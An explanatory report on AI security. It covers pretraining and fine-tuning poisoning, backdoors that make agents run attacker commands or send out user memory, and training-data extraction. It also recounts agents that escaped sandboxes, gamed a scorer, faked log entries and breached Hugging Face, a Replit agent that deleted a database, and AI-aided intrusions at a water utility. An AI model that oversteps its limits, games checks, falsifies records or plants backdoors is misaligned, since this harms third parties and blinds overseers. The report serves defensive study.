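Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They ran the test on saved copies of pages, so they didn't post anything on real sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the overall chance:

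0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would therefore have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Automated commenting makes that feasible, but the estimate is low because it assumes that every page with comments would accept the attacker's and that no moderator would delete it.

Buying expired domains that a dataset links to takes less effort. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), this could poison 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million, for about $60.

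### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, and the largest model they trained was much smaller than today's leading ones. Gibberish is also a mild harm, which they chose because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A model usually needs post-training before anyone can tell whether it will, for example, write malicious code.

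In a separate test, the researchers planted a more harmful trigger. They poisoned fine-tuning data so that the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that is harder than putting a page on the web.

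A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three small models, then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

The backdoor survived, and it worked far better when the trigger was ordinary text. One such trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. With this trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

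These are best-of-32 scores, which count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of just 8% per attempt would be enough to score 92.7%, because

1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 93%.

The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes each individual attempt look more dangerous than it may be.

The strong result also took about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A backdoor that makes an agent do something specific may therefore need much more poisoned text than one that produces gibberish. The ordinary trigger might have worked on more prompts with this amount of poison, but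 Hu and colleagues didn't test it.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this study: the ordinary trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of poison, which made models favor one brand. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Neither result may hold for models hundreds of times larger.

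Developers can also inherit a backdoor by starting from someone else's model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding models a backdoor that worked every time, then fine-tuned them on clean data. After that, the backdoor worked 20% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% of the time in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives a score for each attempt, then removed almost none of what was left. When the researchers designed the smaller model's backdoor to withstand fine-tuning, it still worked 76% of the time after both stages.

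In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on examples of preferred answers did better, switching off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Together, these results suggest that later training usually weakens a backdoor, but developers can't count on it to remove one.

### False medical claims

Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger, by teaching a model something false. In a *Nature Medicine* study from January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the work took place, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that would be one million tokens.

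One of the team's examples was a fabricated study claiming that surgeons could safely open a patient's skull without anesthesia. An attacker could hide such text in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but software might collect it as training data. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US government health agency, presents the team's research as a warning about patient safety. The team simulated the attack, so the research doesn't show that any patient received bad advice because of poisoned data.

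Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, and *PoisonForge* (2026) found the same problem with general benchmarks. The study fine-tuned 12 models on data in which ten examples, or 1%, were poisoned to push the model toward a chosen answer on certain tasks. Under the most effective settings, the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of the models, while their benchmark scores stayed within one percentage point of the originals. A benchmark measures average performance, so it can easily miss a fault that affects only a few subjects.

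Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content and missed about 8%. The figure doesn't measure how often the check flags correct advice, which matters to doctors who have to respond to the alarms.

### An agent that sends out its user's data

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoor that steals information. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it as a specialist assistant for a certain group, such as people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and waits for users to download it. The trigger is a combination of words that these users would naturally type.

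When a question contains the trigger words, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, as assistants with long-term memory often do. It then sends that information to the attacker inside what looks like an ordinary web search, and still gives the user a helpful answer.

The researchers tested three models with synthetic data in a closed environment. The backdoor activated for more than 94% of questions containing the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, it activated for no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions. The attacker's server could also reply with text that led the user to reveal more. Zhang and Pei estimate that a long conversation could leak most of a user's profile, but they call this an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering.

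Like EchoLeak, this attack needs access to private data and a way to send it out, but no stranger has to send the agent anything, because the malicious behavior is already in the model's weights. Two products that filter what an agent reads let through about 99% of the attacker's replies that contained only relevant information. The stolen data left in the outgoing request, which the filters didn't inspect. Zhang and Pei recommend restricting which servers an agent can contact, and not letting it both read private memory and contact an arbitrary server in the same task.

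### How researchers measure memorization

A model can also leak data that nobody planted. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts its training text better, and memorizing a passage is sometimes the easiest way to do that. Memorization is much more likely when a passage is repeated in the training data.

*The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that researchers define memorization in several ways. A passage is extractable if someone can get the model to produce it without supplying it first. A common test gives the model the beginning of a training document, often 50 tokens, and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the original exactly. Exact matching misses passages that differ by only a comma, so some researchers also count close matches.

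In membership inference, an attacker tries only to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, confirming that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

A third method plants a random secret in the training data, much as Dragos planted keys in prompts, and then measures how strongly the model favors it over the alternatives:

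exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(the real secret's rank).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model ranks the real one as the most likely, the exposure is about 30. If it ranks the real one in the middle, as random guessing would on average, the exposure is 1.

### From phone numbers to whole books

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one person's name, address and phone number. Two years later, Carlini and others extracted thousands of passages from ChatGPT with an odd request that made it drop its usual conversational style. Post-training had taught ChatGPT to behave like an assistant but had not erased what it memorized earlier.

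*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly exact passages from several companies' commercial models and, in a few cases, entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model could hardly produce such long matches by chance. But the researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorized, so their results don't show what share of all books a model could reproduce.

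In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three commercial models on one author's work, and the models began to reproduce books by unrelated authors. About 90% of the recovered passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two large collections of web text. This suggests that the developers had trained on complete copies of the books, and that the models had stored text they didn't normally output.

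There is less evidence about private records. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cites studies in which models leaked full names, addresses and phone numbers. The book results prove that large models can store long passages, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a model is to reveal a particular person's medical history. A popular book may appear in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, while a private letter may appear only once. Outsiders also struggle to check whether an apparent leak is real, because AI companies rarely publish their training data and a model can invent a convincing address.

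### Records in the weights and records in a log

The Dragos study concerned prompts that people copied from servers or logs. A log records exactly what someone typed, usually with the date and account. A thief who gets into the log can take everything in it. The company can delete a record by erasing it and its backups.

A model's weights hold traces of an unknown portion of the training data, some exact and some garbled, rather than such a list. An attacker has to extract these traces by prompting the model, so the weights are a much less convenient target for someone who wants a particular password. But every copy of the model contains the same memorized text, and anyone allowed to use the model can try to extract it.

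If a company trains a model on its customers' chats, deleting a chat from the log afterwards doesn't remove it from the model. A company can avoid this by keeping a promise not to train on customers' data.

A chatbot that reveals a private file may have retrieved it from a search index, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, rather than memorized it. In that case, the fix is to correct the access rules, and retraining the model wouldn't help.

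### Checking sources and removing duplicates

A developer can reduce both risks by controlling the training data. Choosing trusted sources makes poisoning harder, and removing phone numbers or medical records before training keeps the model from learning them. But pretraining needs so much text that developers rely on automatic filters, which have to be nearly perfect if 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a trigger. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison written as sample conversations, and ordinary prose is also harder for a filter to spot.

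Removing duplicates from training data helps privacy more than security. It reduces the repetition that leads to memorization, though a passage can still survive in many slightly different versions. When Graf and colleagues tried it against planted comments, just as many got through. Having another model rewrite the training text worked better against gibberish but still left about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact.

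### Searching for triggers

Once a model exists, its developer can look for hidden triggers by testing many inputs and watching for strange behavior. Trying everything is impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

possible triggers just three tokens long, and testing a million of them per second would take about 32 years. Cleverer methods use the model's internal calculations to narrow the search, but they work best when the developer knows what bad behavior to look for. An ordinary file path as a trigger makes the search harder still, because nothing about it looks suspicious.

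Anthropic points out that defenders have one advantage, because attackers must choose their poisoned data first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. For agents, Hu and colleagues think checking each command before it runs is more practical, since a backdoored agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

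Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) sets how far the record can change the odds of any result, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the data. The table shows how confident the attacker could become after studying the model, if we ignore δ.

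| ε | Most that one record can multiply a probability by | Attacker's maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks often achieve much less. But a company that advertises differential privacy without stating its epsilon promises very little.

The training software provides this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the weights, then adding random noise. The noise hides individual records but also makes it harder for the model to learn. Google's VaultGemma, a small model released in September 2025, used differential privacy throughout pretraining, and Google likened its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Few companies would accept such weak performance in a general-purpose assistant, though it may be worthwhile for a model trained on patients'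 records.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If someone's address appears in ten documents and the guarantee covers one document, the effective epsilon for the address is ten times as large. For the same reason, differential privacy offers no useful guarantee against the combined effect of 250 poisoned documents.

### Why deleting a record from a model is hard

A company asked to delete a person's data can find and delete the matching rows in a database, but it can't do the same in a model trained on that data. Each record slightly changed many of the model's weights, and other records changed the same weights. To subtract one record's effect, the company would need to know how all the later training would have gone without it.

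The only certain way to remove a record from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. A developer can reduce the cost by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that only one part needs retraining, but this tends to make the system less capable.

Cheaper methods train the finished model to stop producing the record, or filter it from the output. Either may be enough to stop an ordinary user from seeing someone's phone number. But the commercial models that began reproducing books after fine-tuning had also seemed not to reveal them beforehand, so the absence of a record from a model's output is poor evidence that the model no longer contains it. If the developer has already released the weights, people who downloaded them will still have the old version.

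## Breaches and data loss caused by AI agents with no attacker directing them

An AI agent can break into a company or destroy its data even when nobody has hijacked the agent or tampered with its training. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

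### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and must use it to obtain a "flag", secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked some of the safeguards in the version available to the public.

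Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal server that agents could download software packages from.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the named flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other while looking for ways to cheat. Comparing the two groups gives

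(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up in these discussions as a solved one.

### Warnings from May to July

The behavior began before the July test, and it occurred in ordinary work as well as hacking. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach. It attacked the package server to try to reach the internet, but failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to reply. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

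On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the test, where they saw agents using the server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, and it continued until the agents' activity took the server down on July 4.

OpenAI then took the server offline, fixed the weakness the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, which develops the server software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. It said the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was.

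Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. This criticism seems fair, since OpenAI fixed the server without changing what made the agents attack it. Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and 13. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

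The agents divided up the work and developed rules for who could change shared files. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents.

Sharing information let the agents do things that none could have done alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it never saw how the scoring worked. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that posted information about the scoring process to the board.

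The board also worked somewhat like an indirect prompt injection, except that other agents had written the text and no attacker had planted it.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's systems expose some of their own credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on those systems. They went from the first compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

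Chance may have limited the damage. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the internal network and the staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.

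The agents took much less customer data than their access might have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) states that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking tests. They also read some technical records of customers' searches. Criminals directing agents would probably have looked for data that was easier to sell.

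Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Other organizations download and run these, so one altered file could have spread the breach much further. An agent proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never went into use.

The agents also broke into software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an exposed account at another service to store files. On July 19, agents in a later test read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI reports that none of this affected its customers' data.

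### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through security software that uses a language model to sort real alarms from false ones. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider.

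Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On July 20, nine days after Hugging Face's internal credentials were first stolen, OpenAI linked the theft to the agents. Its staff were investigating an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It had also found OpenAI's server name during its own investigation.

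OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It may be right, but it's easier to design monitoring that catches a known breach than one that catches a new kind.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

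Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without carrying out the required attacks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flags they already had, without attacking Hugging Face.

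The investigators had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every reason that appeared in them:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
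| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail. Most agents showed interest in both, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

A wish for a higher score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to get results that might help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. This may be because OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents.

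### What the agents wrote about their limits

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were "not explicitly hacking" and may not have regarded their actions as cheating. The transcripts published a month later contradict this. They include the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing by writing that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

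More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of these agents did so.

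About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people. But people investigating an incident rely on the same records, so more extensive faking could mislead them too.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact the results. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine how training produced the behavior or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. However, OpenAI also reported that its agents escaped, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, and it had little reason to invent that.

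### Faulty tests or excessive persistence

Many security specialists blame the incident on ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, let thousands of them share a server and a credential, and kept going after several alarms. Hugging Face users had left working credentials publicly accessible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the AI "doesn't change the fix", which is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring.

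This explains how the agents got out and why they could get into Hugging Face, but not why they tried. A student who gets an impossible exam question doesn't usually break into another school to find out how the exam is marked.

The other explanation is that training had taught the models to pursue a goal past the limits people set. OpenAI found evidence of this in its training records. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool to do it, so it took full control of the machine and changed the time that way. Each reward made similar behavior more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

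This persistence also explains why the spreadsheet agent tried to break out in May, although its task had nothing to do with hacking. But persistence would not have got an agent into Hugging Face if every route out of the sandbox had been closed.

OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents attacked the package server in May and June, and again on July 19, when agents using a different research model found keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. These repeated attacks make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", at least as far as the agents' behavior is concerned.

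Both explanations are needed. Correcting the faulty settings would end the problem if they were its only cause, but if the models have also learned to look for ways around obstacles, a more capable one may find a gap that its developers missed. The second escape in July, soon after OpenAI had repaired the server, supports the view that correcting the settings is not enough. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

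### Why the test gives no failure rate for ordinary products

The exact share of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face can't be calculated, because OpenAI has not published the exact number it launched. The 700 that attacked would be 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, or 1.4% if there were 50,000.

A customer could not use either number to estimate how likely an office assistant is to break into another company. The test asked agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, removed some safeguards and let some run for days. The runs also weren't independent, because an agent that found a useful trick shared it with hundreds of others. Whether a run produced hundreds of attackers or none could therefore depend on a single discovery.

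OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. That is a large improvement if it holds up, but even a low rate can produce many attacks when companies use agents for millions of tasks. If the original rate were 1%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 cases in every million similar tasks.

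### Failures at Anthropic and Replit

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, have reached real companies. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Wijk and colleagues write that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute. These cases make it harder to attribute the incidents to one unusual model alone, although faulty test settings played a part at Anthropic too.

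An agent can also do serious damage with access its owner deliberately gave it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live copy that a business depends on, after he had told it not to make changes. A better sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent already had access to the database.

Separate permissions would have helped. An agent can write and test code on a copy of a database, using a credential that doesn't give access to the live one. If that fails, backups limit the damage, provided the agent can't delete them too. Replit's customer restored his data. Hugging Face had no equivalent remedy for stolen credentials, because whoever copied a secret still has it after the file is restored.

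### Containing agents and pausing work

OpenAI's new containment rules require several barriers in case any one fails. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines, which separate their programs more strictly from the host computer. Two independent sets of network controls limit what the agents can reach, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share. The rules also bar high-risk agents from any internet access, including the indirect access that agents used to escape in July.

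The agents needed the package server, but they had also used it to get out of the test environment. OpenAI first removed the shared credential it had given them, then removed the server from the environment.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of software that checks agents' chains of thought and actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. A serious alert is meant to reach staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the June 27 decision to continue the test even though responders knew something was wrong.

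Reading the agents' chains of thought worked well after the incident because the agents had written openly about what they were doing. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, even while they were faking records of their actions. A model that learned to leave its plans out of its chain of thought would be much harder to catch, so monitoring that reasoning can't replace limits on access.

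OpenAI offers a further check in its products, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user. This reviewer was not in use during the test, but it flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records from the incident.

Pausing an agent gives people time to find out what it has done before it does more, but a company can't reliably pause its models unless it knows where every copy is. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked new ones the next day. By July 23, it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and others derived from it. On July 29, it found one more version still running and shut it down.

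After the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

### Telling the victims

Hugging Face had already contained and announced the attack by the time it learned that OpenAI was responsible. A warning a week earlier would have been much more useful. If OpenAI had investigated what its agents were doing outside the sandbox when they first reached the internet in July, it might have warned Hugging Face before the attack began. It could not warn anyone about a breach it hadn't noticed, so prompt notice depends on monitoring.

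A victim of a runaway agent needs to know which credentials it used, what it copied and where it put the copies. Often only the agent's developer has the full record. In this case, agents had placed some of Hugging Face's private data in public datasets, some of it encrypted. Hugging Face's own logs could show that data had left, but OpenAI's transcripts could also show what the agents were looking for.

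METR wants independent researchers to be able to investigate such cases. According to The Decoder, METR thinks they should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. A full investigation could take months, so METR also supports shorter ones that give the public and other affected parties the basic facts sooner.

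Responsibility is less settled. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from its author's experiment in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted the worm's author even though he said he hadn't meant to cause damage. But he had released the worm himself, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, so the comparison doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

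## AI tools used against a water utility

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but people also use AI models for break-ins they plan themselves. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government organizations and a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which later ran the study of planted secrets, to examine the attack on the utility.

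Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker took over much of the utility's office network, then tried and failed to get into the systems that run the water supply. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports nine other victims, all government bodies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11.

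### What the models contributed

Dragos studied more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for jobs such as mapping the network and collecting passwords. It relied entirely on publicly known techniques. When tools failed, Claude corrected them within hours, work that Dragos says would traditionally take days or weeks.

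In January, the attacker told Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude found a server running vNode, software that links industrial equipment to office computers, and identified it as a possible way into the water systems. According to Dragos, the attacker had not asked for industrial targets and showed no real knowledge of them.

The server's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, made a list of default passwords and others the utility might have chosen, and ran a program that tried them all. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

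An ordinary password therefore seems to have stopped the attack. The network's security is still a concern, because someone who had broken into the office could reach the login page. Even after getting past that page, the attacker might not have been able to control a pump, depending on how the utility had set up the software.

Dragos concludes that passwords and firewalls will become less adequate as AI improves, and that utilities also need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and prevention worked in this case. But the company also plays down the more alarming claims, saying it has not seen real attackers use AI that can disrupt infrastructure by itself.

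Water utilities other than the one in Monterrey may also have been affected. Unit 42 has described a campaign in which attackers using AI reached municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, though this may overlap with the case Dragos studied.

### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Engineers commonly divide a plant's computers into the levels of the Purdue model, which also appears in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table applies the model to a waterworks.

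| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office network | Email and customers' bills |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Records of past measurements |
| 2 | Control room | Screens for watching and adjusting the process |
| 1 | Controllers | Small computers that start and stop pumps |
| 0 | Field devices | The pumps, valves and sensors themselves |

A well-designed plant also has a separate protective system that uses its own sensors and shutdown equipment to stop a process when a pressure or dose passes a limit. Because the system does only this, engineers can keep it simple and test it thoroughly.

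These layers help only if an attacker has to go through them. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes how attackers reached a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023. The controller was connected directly to the internet and still had its factory password. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand.

### A false command to a chlorine pump

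Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic meters of water an hour, and its dosing pump adds 1 gram of chlorine to each cubic meter, or 1,000 grams an hour. An attacker who has gained access to the control room's computers sets the pump to 10,000 grams an hour.

The false command must first get past the controller, and it fails there if the controller's program rejects any setting above 2,000 grams an hour. An attacker who can rewrite the program can remove that limit, but the pump's capacity still limits the dose. If the pump can deliver at most 5,000 grams an hour, the dose rises to 5 grams per cubic meter instead of 10.

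The protective system then stops the pump. Its own sensor measures the chlorine downstream, and when the level passes 3 grams per cubic meter, a switch cuts the pump's power, whatever the controller orders. If this takes two minutes, about 33 cubic meters of overdosed water get through. Once they have mixed with normal water in a 2,000-cubic-meter storage tank, the concentration is

(33 × 5 + 1,967 × 1) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 1.07 grams per cubic meter,

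which is barely above normal.

A protective system that cuts off the chlorine works only if the attacker can't reprogram it or falsify its sensor readings, so neither the system nor the sensor should depend on the control network. The operators may not notice the problem, because an attacker who controls their screens can make the readings look normal. Cutting off the chlorine leaves the water untreated, so the plant has to stop the flow or switch to a backup pump. A small utility may not have all of these safeguards.

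### What it takes to cause physical damage

Someone has already written malware for roughly this attack. ZionSiphon targeted Israeli water treatment and desalination plants and was apparently meant to raise chlorine and pressure. It didn't work. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the code for recognizing a target makes the program delete itself, and that the function for changing the chlorine only adds text to a settings file.

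Another attacker, at an Israeli food producer, knew more about the machinery and forced open valves in the refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but few attackers have the engineering knowledge to tell which command will wreck a compressor.

AI models could supply some of that knowledge. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested this on a laboratory copy of a factory's systems, and the models achieved all eight attack goals. In one run, a model went from breaking in to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the final test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it, after a person had given permission.

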